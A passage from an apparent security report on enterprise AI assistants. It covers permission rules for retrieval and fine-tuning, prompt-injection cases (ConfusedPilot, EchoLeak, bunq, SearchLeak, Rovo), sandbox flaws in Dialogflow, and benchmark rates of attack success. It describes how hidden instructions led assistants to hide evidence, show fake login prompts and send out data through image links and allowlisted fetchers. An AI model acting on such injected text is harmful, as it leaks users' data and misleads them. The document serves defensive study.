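Suppose Alice asks her assistant to draft a reply to Bob. Alice may read the price list, the delivery schedule and the revenue report, and Bob may read only the price list and the delivery schedule:

{prices, schedule, revenue} ∩ {prices, schedule} = {prices, schedule}.

With delegated access alone, the assistant could also use the revenue report, because Alice is allowed to read it. If Bob had hidden an instruction in his email, the reply might then give him the revenue figure, disguised as a harmless detail that Alice would readily approve. Under the proposed rule, the model never receives the report, so it cannot put the report's figure in the reply. If Alice copies in Charlie, who is allowed to read only the price list, the assistant can't use the schedule either.

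The rule gives a much firmer guarantee than a filter on the reply, but it is very strict, because people often write to colleagues to tell them something they could not have looked up. Bhatt and colleagues therefore let Alice consent to the use of a document when she reviews the draft. Her consent has to name the document, because she could not detect a disguised figure by reading the draft. An assistant that sends mail without review must leave the document out. Customers may have access to almost none of the company's files, so an assistant drafting replies to them would have to ask for consent constantly or work with very little information.

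The Cloud Security Alliance also recommends limiting agents in shared workspaces, where the whole team sees each answer, to data that every member is allowed to see. If the assistant checks only the permissions of people on the team when it answers, someone who joins later can read earlier answers in the history unless the workspace hides them.

### Models trained on company documents

A company can also fine-tune a model, which means continuing its training on the company's own documents so that it learns their content and style. A search index stores passages separately, each with its own permissions, so a filter can exclude the ones a user isn't allowed to see. Fine-tuning mixes all the documents into one set of numbers inside the model, which a filter can't separate by permission. Anyone who uses the model might therefore get back something from a restricted document, either word for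 word or in a paraphrase that reveals just as much.

Bhatt and colleagues therefore move the check to the model itself. If D is the set of documents used for fine-tuning, the company may let user u have the model only when

(u, d) ∈ R for every d in D.

None of the weaker protections considered gives a guarantee. Differential privacy, a training method that limits how much any single document can influence the model, comes closest. But a secret such as a pay policy may appear in hundreds of related documents, and limiting the influence of all of them at once would make the model nearly useless.

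The strict rule forces a choice between training on many documents and serving many people. Suppose Alice and Bob may both read 100 handbook pages, and Alice alone may read another 300 engineering files. A shared model can learn from only the 100 pages, while a model for Alice can learn from all 400. One measure that Bhatt and colleagues consider is the number of users multiplied by the number of documents:

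shared model: 2 × 100 = 200

Alice's model: 1 × 400 = 400.

By this measure the company should build Alice's model, which leaves Bob with nothing. An administrator who wants to serve both can instead choose the users first and train the model only on documents that all of them may read. Finding the best combination for thousands of people takes too much computation, so as a shortcut Bhatt and colleagues start with the groups already in the documents' permission lists and add anyone else who may read the same documents. Microsoft put an early version of this method into Copilot Tuning, its service for fine-tuning models on company documents.

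Permission changes are much harder to handle in a shared model than in search. If Bob loses access to one handbook page, a search filter can drop that page for him within minutes. The company can't remove the page from the shared model on request, so it has to end Bob's access to the model or train a new one without the page. Bhatt and colleagues leave changing permissions to future work, along with permissions that were wrong from the start, so an overshared file passes their test for every employee who can open it.

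### ConfusedPilot and documents that shape other people's answers

All these checks control who may read a document. *ConfusedPilot* (RoyChowdhury, Luo and colleagues, 2024) showed that an employee could do damage with a document that everyone was entitled to read. The researchers tested the then-current version of Copilot in a fictional company, where a saleswoman wanted to mislead a sales director about how well a product was selling.

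A false sales report alone did not work. Copilot presented it next to the genuine one, with links to both, and the contradiction would have made the director suspicious. The attack succeeded when the false report also contained text directed at Copilot. Copilot then left out the genuine report, and in a variant it gave no source for its answer. RoyChowdhury and colleagues call this a confused deputy because the saleswoman got Copilot to leave out a report that she had no permission to change or hide herself. A permission filter would not have helped, since the director was allowed to read both reports.

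They also found that a document could keep influencing Copilot's answers after its owner deleted it, which they traced to stored copies. Saved answers and outdated permissions have the same weakness, and here it could disclose text the owner believed was gone.

The experiments tested Copilot as it was in 2024, and Microsoft has since added controls over what it may use. One is the label policy for emails. Another, described in itelio's *Microsoft Purview* post on external mail, keeps emails from outside the company out of Copilot's source material. This option was released between June and August 2026 and is off by default. It would exclude a stranger's email, but not the ordinary file that the saleswoman in ConfusedPilot shared with her colleagues.

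## Prompt injection through emails, documents and web pages

The saleswoman in ConfusedPilot needed a company account to share her false report. An outsider can reach the same kind of assistant by email, because Copilot and similar tools search the messages that employees receive. The assistant may also read documents from suppliers, forms filled in by customers, and web pages that anyone could have written. If the model follows an instruction in such text, it acts with the access of the employee using it.

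### Why models follow text from strangers

A language model reads its input as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The application joins the operator's instructions s, the user's request u and any outside content d into one sequence. To produce an answer, the model repeatedly estimates

P(next token | s, u, d).

The model processes outside content in the same way as the rest of its input. Developers put markers between the parts, but the markers are tokens too, and the model follows them only as far as it has been trained to. An email can therefore change what the assistant does, even when the employee only wanted a summary of it. Any tool call that the email triggers runs with the employee's permissions.

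Web developers have long dealt with a similar problem in SQL, the language that most business databases use. A carelessly written website builds a database command by pasting in whatever a visitor types, such as a surname to look up. If the visitor types SQL instead, the database may run it and disclose or change its contents. Developers prevent this with parameterized queries, in which the website sends the database a fixed command with an empty slot and sends the visitor's text separately. The database then treats that text only as a value, even if it is a complete command.

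David C of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) argued in December 2025 that language models have no equivalent, because they make no inherent distinction between data and instructions. In one of David C's examples, recruiters ask a model whether CVs meet their requirements, and one candidate's CV contains a hidden instruction to approve it. The recruiters can't keep the CV from influencing the verdict, because the model has to read it to reach one.

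David C worries that engineers who remember SQL injection will expect a complete fix for prompt injection and trust whatever a vendor sells as one. SQL injection attacks peaked around 2010, after many websites had adopted databases without protecting them, and safe defaults became common only after a decade of breaches. He fears that companies are now repeating this pattern with AI.

According to one passage, the risk of prompt injection "can't be mitigated", while another gives only "a good chance" that nobody will ever properly mitigate it. The second claim is easier to defend, because the lack of a built-in boundary between instructions and data in current models doesn't prove that nobody could design a model with one.

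David C's practical advice holds under either version. Operators should assume that an outsider who misleads the model can do anything the assistant's tools allow, and should reconsider using a model where the remaining risk is unacceptable.

### EchoLeak

The best-known case is EchoLeak (CVE-2025-32711), a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that researchers at Aim Labs named and reported to Microsoft in January 2025. The fix had reached customers by June 11, according to *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability* (Willison, 2025).

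An outsider with no account could obtain a company's private data by sending one email to an employee. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack as zero-click, meaning that the employee did not have to click on anything. If the employee asked Copilot an ordinary question and its search happened to retrieve the email, Copilot read the email alongside the company's own material. The email's text could then lead Copilot to include private details in its answer in a form that made the employee's software send them to the outsider's server.

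The outsider could get whatever was in Copilot's context at that moment, such as passages from documents and earlier messages in the conversation. Delegated access worked as intended and limited the leak to what that employee was allowed to read. How much this protected a company depended on how well it had restricted access to its files. If a salary file is mistakenly open to 2,000 employees, an outsider could get it through any of their assistants.

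Several of Microsoft's safeguards against this kind of attack failed in turn. A classifier meant to detect emails containing instructions for Copilot missed this one. Copilot was also supposed to remove links to unapproved addresses from its answers, but the filter did not cover every form of link. The filter for images, which can load without a click, had the same gap. The last safeguard was a content security policy, which lists the addresses from which the page may load content, but it included a Microsoft Teams service that could forward requests to other servers.

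Only the classifier had to judge what a piece of text meant. The other safeguards were ordinary programs that relied on incomplete lists, which developers can complete. EchoLeak therefore depended partly on conventional bugs, and fixing them closed this route. The underlying weakness, that Copilot reads strangers' mail and private documents together, is harder to remove. As long as it remains, another gap in the outer safeguards could expose the same data.

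Willison argues that systems generally become vulnerable when they combine access to private data, exposure to text from untrusted sources and a way to send data out. Willison also compares the cause to SQL injection. David C calls that comparison dangerous because of the remedy it suggests, though both attribute prompt injection to the model's inability to separate text by source.

There is no publicly known case of anyone using EchoLeak against a company before it was fixed. The words "Real-World" and "Exploit" in the full title of Reddy and Gujral's paper refer to a working attack on a real product, not to known use by criminals. The lack of known cases is only somewhat reassuring, because a victim might not have noticed the attack. According to Willison's account, the email could also lead Copilot not to cite it, so the employee would have seen an answer with no sign that the email was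 involved.

### The bunq banking assistant

An outsider can also do harm without extracting any data. *How we helped Bunq secure their financial AI assistant* (Vissers and Van hamme, 2026) describes a test of the assistant in the app of bunq, a digital bank with more than 20 million customers. Vissers and Van hamme work for Blue41, a security company that bunq had brought in.

Anyone who sends money to a bunq customer can add a description to the payment. The testers sent two cents with a description containing instructions for the assistant. When the customer asked about recent transactions, the assistant read the description along with the other records. It then showed the customer a fake request to log in again, which appeared to come from the bank.

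Such a message is much more convincing than an ordinary fraudulent email because it appears inside the bank's app, in answer to the customer's question, and can mention real transactions. A customer who complied could have given the attacker login details.

Permission checks would not have helped, because customers may read their own transactions. Limits on outgoing data would not have stopped the false message either, because it went only to the customer. David C's advice to consider the worst that an outsider could do with the assistant's tools is incomplete, because an assistant that cannot move money can still persuade its user to do something harmful.

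Bunq's filters for malicious text missed this description because it looked much like ordinary transaction data. Vissers and Van hamme report that they and bunq confirmed the fix together. The measures they had discussed included withholding unnecessary transaction fields from the model, restricting links in its answers and monitoring its behavior.

Withholding the fields is the most reliable of these, since a model can't follow instructions it never receives. But it makes the assistant less useful, because people often ask a banking app what a payment was for.

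This was a controlled demonstration, and Blue41 sells protection against such attacks. Vissers and Van hamme do not report that anyone used the flaw against a real customer.

### Detectors, marked text and training

Operators and developers mainly defend against injected instructions in three ways. They can try to detect the instructions before the model acts on them, mark outside text so that the model is less likely to follow instructions in it, or train the model to ignore instructions from unauthorized sources.

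A detector is usually a second, smaller model that flags anything in incoming content that looks like an instruction to the assistant. Google uses such classifiers for Gemini, filters suspicious links, and asks the user for confirmation. Anthropic runs what it calls probes on the results of tool calls in many of its products. David C points out that a detector that matches only known phrases is weak because an attacker can reword an instruction endlessly.

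A detector also has to leave ordinary mail alone, which limits how strict it can be. Suppose a company receives 100,000 emails a day, ten of which contain injected instructions, and its detector catches 95% of attacks and wrongly flags 1% of harmless messages. It would flag

10 × 0.95 + 99,990 × 0.01 ≈ 9.5 + 1,000

messages a day. Fewer than one in a hundred of the flagged messages would be an attack, and an attack would still get through every other day on average. If the operator makes the detector stricter, employees lose more legitimate mail.

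An easier defense is to mark outside text by enclosing it in tags or changing its appearance, so that the model can recognize where it begins and ends. David C cites Microsoft research in which such marking made attacks harder. But unlike a parameterized query, which prevents a database from running input as commands, marking doesn't prevent the model from following instructions in the text. It only gives the model better information about the text's source, which the model still has to use correctly.

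Developers train models to give the system prompt priority over the user's message and to treat text in a document or web page only as information. This training requires many examples of attacks. Google DeepMind (2025) described using an automated system to generate injections aimed at sensitive information, then training Gemini to ignore them and complete the user's original request. SecurityWeek reported the effect on one attack method that revises its wording after each failure. In an email scenario, its success rate fell from 99.8% against Gemini 2.0 to 53.6% against Gemini 2.5.

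OpenAI trains a model called GPT-Red to find attacks, then uses those attacks to train its new models. In a test, OpenAI had GPT-Red and human testers attack an older model, GPT-5.1, in scenarios GPT-Red had not been trained on. GPT-Red succeeded in 84% of the scenarios and the humans in 13%.

When attackers adapt to a particular defense, they often defeat defenses that had performed well against fixed collections of known attacks.

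### How often current models follow injected instructions

The most widely reported test comes from Gray Swan, which runs public competitions to mislead leading models with injected instructions. The company selects winning entries that worked on several models and tries them on new ones. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1, released on September 1, describes a test with 1,804 of these attacks in 37 scenarios. The model writes code, calls tools or operates a computer through its screen, and an attack succeeds when the model follows the injected instruction. The attackers' goals include stealing private data, destroying data and making unauthorized payments.

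Attackers had a 0.4% chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 with a single attempt and a 4.8% chance within 15 attempts. Fable 5.1 did better, at 0.1% and 1.0%. The successful attacks on Fable 5.1 were concentrated in screen operation, where attackers succeeded within 15 attempts 4.1% of the time, compared with 0.0% for tool calls. This is encouraging for operators, because most office assistants work through tool calls rather than screen operation.

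OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports an attack success rate of 8.5% within 15 attempts on a nearly identical set of 1,810 attacks, down from 27.0% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. The test conditions differed, so the results don't show that Fable 5.1 is eight times safer than Astra. OpenAI tested Astra with safeguards on, while Anthropic switched off its prompt-injection protections. Anthropic also notes that models targeted in the competitions tend to do worse because the attacks fit them better, and it leaves those models out of its comparison.

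*FrontierBreach* tests a different kind of work: long professional tasks, such as analyzing a bond portfolio. PromptArmor, a security vendor, adds attacks to these tasks, based on ones its staff have found in real products. The attacks have goals such as data theft, ransomware and unauthorized changes to systems. The attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the attack succeeds. The table compares this rate with the Gray Swan results, in percent.

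| Model | Gray Swan, within 15 attempts | FrontierBreach |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 1.0 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | – | 10.0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 4.8 | 10.0 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 8.5 | 7.6 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0 | 33.3 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | – | 4.3 |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | – | 2.4 |

Google's Gemini 4 models did best in PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach*, but the margins of error are wide: ±2.2 percentage points for Carbon and ±4.2 for Fable 5.2. The published rates and margins are consistent with about 210 runs per model, probably 42 cases run five times each, so Carbon's 2.4% attack success rate would represent five successful attacks. If the runs repeat the same cases, the true uncertainty is larger than the stated margins. PromptArmor also has a commercial interest in high attack success rates, and advertises that its attacks succeed more often than those in other benchmarks.

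The two tests rank Opus 5 and GPT-6 Astra differently, and neither difference is large enough to show which is safer. Both found a large improvement from GPT-5.6 Sol to Astra, with the attack success rate falling by about two-thirds in one test and three-quarters in the other. Many other models did much worse in *FrontierBreach*. Attacks succeeded in 50.0% of cases against Kimi K3.1 Pro and 91.4% against Grok 4.5, and averaged 34.9% across the first 21 models tested. Mellafe Zuvic's 27-model sweep found a similarly large gap between cheap and flagship models.

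OpenAI's own test gives a lower success rate for attacks on Astra, 0.21%, compared with 3.77% for Sol. GPT-Red generates the attacks, and OpenAI uses the same kind of attacker in training, so the test partly measures how well the model learned to resist attacks like those it was trained on. The results for Sol also show that attacks in outside content are much harder to handle than attacks in a user's own messages. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* gives a success rate of about 0.05% for direct attacks on Sol, roughly one seventy-fifth of the rate for indirect attacks. The article adds that such percentages are not the probability of a breach at a real company.

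A model's score can change considerably when the attacks change. The Decoder reported an attack success rate of 2.0% within 15 attempts for Opus 5 on an earlier version of Gray Swan's test. The 4.8% in Anthropic's *System Card* (September 22, 2026) comes from a version with nine more scenarios and 670 more attacks. The Decoder also reported that no attack succeeded against Opus 5 as a browser agent in 129 scenarios, but the *System Card* describes browser attacks, first developed against an older Claude model, that still succeed against recent ones when additional safeguards are off. The newer Claude Opus 5.5 performed about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in the card.

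### What a trained attacker achieves

Anthropic uses Shade, an attacking program from Gray Swan, to test what happens when an attacker prepares for a particular situation, which fixed collections of attacks can't show. Gray Swan trains Shade on 40 coding scenarios against earlier Claude models, then gives it 200 attempts at each scenario against the new models. The table shows the results for models that reason before they answer.

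| Model | Successful attempts | Scenarios with a success | Successful attempts with detectors | Scenarios with a success, with detectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 9.26% | 31 of 40 | 2.05% | 18 of 40 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 2.68% | 27 of 40 | 0.39% | 11 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.3% | 7 of 40 | 0.09% | 5 of 40 |

Fable 5.1 has the best score of any Claude model on Gray Swan's fixed attacks, which succeeded within 15 attempts in only 0.3% of its coding scenarios. Against Shade, it did much worse than the less capable Sonnet 5. An operator who chose a coding model only by its score on the fixed attacks might therefore choose badly. The detectors blocked most of the attempts that would have succeeded against Fable 5.1, but Shade still succeeded at least once in almost half the scenarios.

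Anthropic calls this test deliberately permissive because real attackers usually don't know how the target has set up its assistant, and 200 attempts give a company many chances to notice. Both points are fair, but the first is weaker for a widely sold product because an attacker can buy the same assistant and practice on it, even without knowing the company's exact settings.

### How low rates accumulate

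If every attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in n attempts would be

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

For Opus 5 on Gray Swan's fixed attacks, the chance that a single attempt succeeds (p) is 0.004, so the formula predicts a 5.8% chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds (1 − 0.996¹⁵ ≈ 0.058). The measured rate was slightly lower, at 4.8%.

Over more attempts, the formula's estimate becomes much too high. VentureBeat reported results for Claude Opus 4.6, a model from February 2026, when it operated a computer through its screen. Without safeguards, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time. At that rate, the formula predicts that at least one of 200 attempts is practically certain to succeed. The measured rate over 200 attempts was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them. Likewise, Shade had a 2.05% chance of success per attempt against Fable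 5.1 with detectors. The formula predicts at least one success in about 39 of the 40 scenarios, but Shade succeeded in only 18.

The discrepancy arises because the attempts aren't independent. Failures cluster in particular situations, as they do with access rules in a system prompt, and an operator can't tell from a few unsuccessful attacks whether its assistant is in one of those situations.

An attacker can also try many targets once instead of one target many times. Anthropic gives the example of one email sent to a thousand inboxes, where it can mislead every assistant that summarizes it. If each assistant had an independent 0.1% chance of following the instruction, the chance that at least one did would be

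1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 0.63.

In practice, the assistants would not fail independently if they all used the same model, and the email might mislead most of them or none. The expected number of successful attacks would still be one, but a shared model makes hundreds of leaks at once more likely, and a company would much prefer a single leak to even a small chance of that.

### Can training make the risk small enough?

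Someone can accept everything David C says about how models work and still expect training to solve most of the problem. A bank clerk has no built-in boundary between data and instructions either, but has learned whose instructions count and will rarely empty the safe because a customer's letter says to. On this view, a model can learn the same thing, and the missing boundary matters only if the failure rate remains high.

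Recent results support this view. Programs such as GPT-Red find new attacks faster than people do, so developers no longer have to wait for criminals to reveal them. Outside tests also show large improvements within a single generation of models. In one OpenAI test, an agent came across a message board with instructions to disclose private information or approve improper access. GPT-5.6 Sol followed the instructions in 52% of runs and GPT-6 Astra in none, even though OpenAI had repeatedly revised the test to provoke failures.

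Training can also be worthwhile even if it doesn't stop every attack. SecurityWeek describes the realistic purpose of security as making attacks harder and more expensive. If attempts were independent, the fall in the attack success rate from 3.77% to 0.21% in OpenAI's test would raise the average number of attempts needed for one success from about 27 to about 480. Each failed attempt gives the company another chance to catch the attacker.

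The comparison with a clerk is less reassuring than it seems, because companies that use the same model share its weaknesses, while a trick that fools one clerk may fail with the next. An attacker can also rehearse on a copy of the model, which isn't possible with a clerk. Attempts are cheap too, with an email costing less than the two cents spent on the bunq attack.

A success rate for prompt injection that each customer could tolerate can still give the assistant's maker good reason to worry. Suppose a company's assistant reads 20 well-made attacks a year and follows each with a probability of 0.1%. The company faces a risk of about 2% a year, which might be acceptable if the worst outcome is a misleading summary. If 10,000 companies use the same assistant with the same risk, about 200 of them would have an incident every year.

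Training has therefore weakened the case for keeping models away from outside text altogether, but it does not yet justify letting a model that reads such text make payments or send out confidential files with no other check. An attack success rate of 1.0% within 15 attempts is impressively low for a language model, but a bank would not accept it in the program that authorizes transfers. Such actions need a safeguard that still works after the model has been misled, which designs such as CaMeL aim to provide.

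### Evidence of criminal use

Underhill (2026), in *Cybercriminals Turn to Indirect Prompt Injection Attacks*, reported in August that criminals were developing indirect prompt injection tools to target AI agents. This preparation makes attempts against companies more likely, but it does not establish that anyone has lost data or money because an enterprise AI tool followed an attacker's instructions.

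Security researchers carried out the EchoLeak and bunq attacks, which showed what an outsider could achieve. The Instagram takeovers did harm real people, but those attackers typed their requests directly to the chatbot and did not need to hide instructions in emails.

Real thefts of this kind could be hard to recognize. A company investigating a leaked document may find only that an employee's assistant opened it with valid access, and the email that caused this may look harmless. The small number of public cases is therefore weak evidence that such thefts are rare.

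## Separating AI features from internal networks and the open internet

For a misleading email to make an assistant leak a company's files, some program has to contact the attacker's server, and where that program runs determines which servers it can contact. In EchoLeak, the employee's software sent a request to a Microsoft Teams service, which forwarded it to the attacker's server. An operator who controls these connections can limit the damage even when the model follows the email's instructions.

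### Where the parts of an AI feature run

An assistant looks like one program on the screen, but its parts run in several places with different connections.

The model service often belongs to another company. By default, Rovo, the assistant in Atlassian's office software, uses both models hosted by Atlassian and models from outside providers. Some large customers can ask Atlassian to limit Rovo to the models it hosts itself. This choice affects who processes the customer's text but has little effect on what the model can break into, because the model service only receives and returns text.

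An AI assistant connects to other systems through its tools. If it can run code, the code often runs in the vendor's cloud. If it can open web pages, a program called a fetcher requests them. Connectors link it to mail, files and databases, some of which are behind the company's firewall, which blocks connections from outside. People tend to forget that the employee's browser, which displays the answer, can also contact outside servers, for instance to load an image.

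### What a user can reach by asking

Suppose an employee working from home gives the assistant the address of the company's payroll server and asks it to log in. If the assistant has no tool that opens addresses, nothing contacts the server, and the model can only write about it. If it has such a tool but the tool runs in the vendor's data center, the company's firewall blocks the request as it would any other from outside. If the tool runs on a machine inside the company's network, the request reaches the server, and only the server's own login can prevent access.

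For each tool t, let N(t) be the addresses that its machine can connect to and V(t) the addresses that its code accepts. By asking, a user can directly reach only the addresses in

N(t) ∩ V(t)

for at least one of the tools. A persuasive user may get the model to call a tool when it shouldn't, but no wording adds an address to either set. A tool that runs code written by the model accepts practically any address, so for that tool only the network sets a limit.

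A model may nevertheless generate text saying that it logged in to the payroll server, and even a list of the server's files. This output is not evidence of access, because models are trained on many file listings and can generate a plausible one without connecting to anything.

Security researchers sometimes give too much weight to an AI tool's claims about what it can access. *RovoBlast* (2026), by the data-security company Varonis, describes asking Rovo which sources it could read. Its answer listed Slack, Google Workspace, Microsoft 365, relational databases and several others, which Varonis called "an honest list of everywhere it can look into". The list may well be right, since Rovo has connectors for more than 50 platforms, but a model can name a product that nobody has connected. A record on Bugcrowd, a site where researchers report flaws to companies, is much better evidence. According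 to the news site The Hacker News (2026), it describes a demonstration that extracted a private access key from Confluence, Atlassian's internal wiki.

An AI tool can leak data and still give a normal-looking answer. In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user who reopened the chat after an attack saw only helpful suggestions about work tickets. The evidence of the leak was in the logs of the server that had received the company's data.

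An operator can test whether an assistant can reach a system by putting a random marker there and asking the assistant for it. The chance of guessing a marker of eight letters and digits is 1 in 36⁸, or about one in three trillion, so an assistant that returns the marker has read it somewhere. If the assistant doesn't return it, the operator still has to check the logs, because the model may have declined to use access that it has.

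### Server-side request forgery and internal addresses

The fetcher inside the company's network is an example of an old problem. Many websites will fetch an address for a visitor, for instance to show a preview of a link. If the visitor supplies the address of a machine inside the website's own network, the server may fetch that too and display the result. Web developers call this server-side request forgery, in which someone induces a server to fetch an address that the requester could not reach. For an address x, the condition is

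x ∉ N(requester) and x ∈ N(server).

This condition is like the one for a confused deputy, except that it involves the server's position on the network instead of its credential. That position can give an attacker access to sensitive systems, because some internal systems don't require a password if their owners assume that only colleagues can connect to them.

An AI assistant may fetch an address that the model took from an email or a document, whereas on an ordinary website the visitor supplies the address. The person behind the request may therefore be an outsider who has never used the assistant.

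The usual control is for the fetcher to refuse any address in the ranges reserved for private networks. It has to check the numerical address it is about to connect to, since an ordinary-looking name can lead to an internal machine, and check again at each redirect. An operator can get firmer protection by running the fetcher on a network with no route to internal systems. This removes internal addresses from N(t), so a mistake in the fetcher's code does not expose them.

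Cloud providers run a metadata service at an internal address that needs particular attention, because programs on a rented machine can contact it to get credentials for other cloud services. If a fetcher or generated code can contact it, an attacker can use a request for a web page to get those credentials.

### SearchLeak and the limits of an allowlist

Attackers can also use server-side request forgery to extract data, as in SearchLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot's search feature that Varonis published on June 15, 2026. An outsider sent an employee a link to Microsoft's own website. If the employee clicked it, Copilot searched the employee's mail, and the title of a message ended up on the outsider's server. Varonis' *SearchLeak* (2026) attributes this to three boundaries that failed one after another.

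The first was the boundary between a link and a request. Copilot ran text contained in the link as though the employee had typed it. This defeats some of the usual defenses against prompt injection, such as marking outside text or training a model to put the user's instructions above those in a document, because the application treats the outsider's words as the user's own. The application could have displayed the text and waited for the employee to send it.

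The second boundary was the display of the answer. Microsoft had a safeguard that turned any web formatting in Copilot's answers into harmless text, but it ran only after the answer was complete. The browser displayed the answer as Copilot wrote it, so by the time the safeguard ran, the browser had already requested an image whose address contained the data.

The third was the list of approved sites from which Microsoft's page could load images, which kept the browser from contacting the outsider's server directly. The list included Microsoft's search engine, Bing, which has a service that fetches an image from any address it receives. The browser contacted Bing, which then contacted the outsider's server. The Teams service in EchoLeak had passed data on in much the same way a year earlier.

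An allowlist is still a good form of egress control, because it blocks every destination that nobody has approved. But its real extent can be much larger than it looks. If A is the list and F(a) is the set of addresses that the approved service a will fetch on request, data can get to

A ∪ F(a₁) ∪ F(a₂) ∪ …

and a single service that fetches anything makes this the whole internet. Long lists are therefore risky. If a list has 50 entries and each has an independent 2% chance of being such a service (an invented figure), the chance that at least one is comes to 1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.64. Varonis advises operators to look for these services in their lists, and to clean up an answer as the browser displays it instead of afterwards.

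Varonis says that every step of the attack was necessary, which implies that fixing any one would have stopped it. But if Microsoft had only stopped running text from links, an outsider might still have supplied the instructions in an email, as in EchoLeak. Fixing the display and the list protects against both methods. Microsoft's *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), an advisory of June 4, describes the flaw (CVE-2026-42824) as fully mitigated, with nothing for customers to do, but does not specify which of the three Microsoft changed.

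The same advisory rates the flaw "critical" but scores it 6.5 out of 10, or medium, on the industry's standard scale, partly because the attack needs a click and can't alter anything. It lists the flaw as not exploited. The demonstration obtained only the title of one email. Varonis argues that an attacker could also have read files and meeting notes, and used security codes from the victim's mail to take over accounts. The claim about files and notes seems right, since Copilot searches everything the employee may open. Taking over an account is harder, because a code usually expires within minutes and the attacker would have to be trying to log in at that moment.

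### Two ways out of Atlassian Rovo

Varonis found nearly the same way into Rovo. A link could fill the chat with an outsider's instructions, and after one click Rovo followed them with the employee's access. Rovo didn't warn that the text came from a link. The Bugcrowd demonstration then got the data out through an image's address, as in SearchLeak, while Varonis emphasizes a Rovo agent that can browse websites by itself.

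According to The Hacker News, Atlassian fixed the link flaw on its own servers on July 8, 2026, and the person who reported the flaw confirmed the fix. The report earned a $6,000 reward.

PromptArmor found a second route that needed no link. In its demonstration, an employee uploaded a document from the internet and asked Rovo to organize some tickets in Jira, Atlassian's task tracker. Hidden instructions in the document led Rovo to add the contents of tickets and wiki pages to an outsider's web address and open it. Rovo didn't ask the employee for approval.

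Rovo's fetcher would open any address, including one the model had just composed, which could contain whatever the model had read. An address that the employee typed or a search returned can carry little of the company's data if Rovo opens it unchanged. The fetcher could have refused any address that neither the employee nor a search had supplied.

The attack also worked with Rovo's web search switched off for the whole organization. According to PromptArmor, the switch removed the search tool but left the tool for opening search results. Atlassian had told customers that with web search disabled, agents "will stay strictly internal", so administrators had reason to think they had closed this route.

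PromptArmor calls the attack "zero-click", but The Hacker News objects that the employee has to upload the file and make a request. That is true of PromptArmor's published example. PromptArmor says the instructions could also arrive in a support ticket or through a connector, which would bring the attack closer to zero-click, but the example doesn't include this.

PromptArmor reported the flaw on May 23, 2026, and received a case number. After two further messages went unanswered, it published on August 5 and said Rovo was still vulnerable. As of August 8, The Hacker News could not confirm a fix, and nobody else had publicly reproduced the finding.

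Rovo now has separate switches for opening public web pages and searching the web, according to Atlassian's *Manage web access for Rovo*. Search works only if page opening is on. Turning off page opening should block the route PromptArmor used, if the switch also covers addresses composed by the model. Atlassian's page does not mention PromptArmor's finding. An operator can test whether the switch blocks this route by turning it off, asking Rovo to open a page on a server the operator controls, and checking that server's log for the request.

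Both Rovo attacks could expose only what the employee was allowed to see. The Hacker News points out that this limit offers little reassurance when an assistant connects so many systems, since one employee's access may cover a large part of the company's work. Varonis recommends disconnecting the systems that Rovo doesn't need and giving it no access to legal, personnel or financial records.

### Shared code and neighboring chatbots in Dialogflow CX

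The third case that summer involved Dialogflow CX, a Google service that companies use to build chatbots for customer support, banking and health care. Developers can add their own code to a chatbot, for instance to check what a customer has typed. Varonis' *Rogue Agent* (2026), published on July 7, reports that someone who could edit one such chatbot could, without misleading a model, take control of others in the same Google Cloud project (the unit in which a company groups its cloud services).

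An operator should run code like this in a sandbox, an isolated environment where the code can't affect anything outside it. A good sandbox serves one chatbot, prevents the code from changing system files, has no open connection to the internet, and holds no credentials. In Dialogflow, all the chatbots with custom code in a project shared one environment that met none of these conditions. Code from one chatbot could replace a system file that handled the code of all the others.

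The intruder could then read live conversations, send them to an outside server, and make any of these chatbots display a false message, such as a request to re-enter a password. Customers would have been unlikely to notice, because the request would have come from the company's real chatbot.

Separate environments would have confined the damage to the chatbot that the intruder could already edit. Blocking outside connections would have helped less, because it would have made stealing conversations much harder but would not have stopped the false messages. Google offers companies a perimeter meant to keep data from leaving their cloud services, but the shared environment lay outside it, so even a company that had set up the perimeter correctly was exposed.

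The attack needed permission to edit a chatbot's playbook, which outlines its conversations. The Hacker News (2026) concludes that the realistic attacker was a malicious employee or someone who had taken over a developer's account. It also points out that this permission appears to cover only content editing but allows its holder to run code. An administrator might reasonably have given it to whoever writes the chatbot's greetings.

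Varonis reported the flaw in November 2025. Google released a first fix in April 2026 and finished fixing it in June. A Google spokesperson told Axios (*Google patched AI chatbot flaw that could have exposed customer conversations*) that the company had "no known indication of customer compromise" and that customers don't need to do anything. Varonis also knows of no real attack, but writes that it and Google both recommend checking past playbook edits for suspicious changes. The check seems worthwhile because customers' logs did not record the change to the shared file, so the edit that introduced it may be the only trace they can find.

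### Credentials within reach of the code

The Dialogflow environment also let code contact the metadata service, from which Varonis obtained a credential for an account belonging to Google. The account had few privileges, so the immediate risk was small. But the credential was a standing credential, meaning it was available whether or not the current task needed it. If Google had later given the account more privileges, all code in the environment would have gained them too.

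Other findings about Google's services show what an attacker can do with a more powerful credential. Tenable's *Google Cloud Platform (GCP) Dialogflow Service Agent Token Leak and Abuse* (2025) describes how someone with access to a Dialogflow chatbot could take over the service account behind it and use its privileges. Palo Alto Networks, another security company, compromised one agent on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building AI applications, and found that the agent's default permissions gave access to a customer's data and to restricted Google source code. Google responded by clarifying its documentation on how the platform uses accounts. This helps customers who read the documentation and narrow the permissions, but a safer default would also protect those who don't.

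The remedy is to keep credentials out of the environment where the code runs, as KedgeFlow does with its gateway, or at least to use ones that expire soon after the task.

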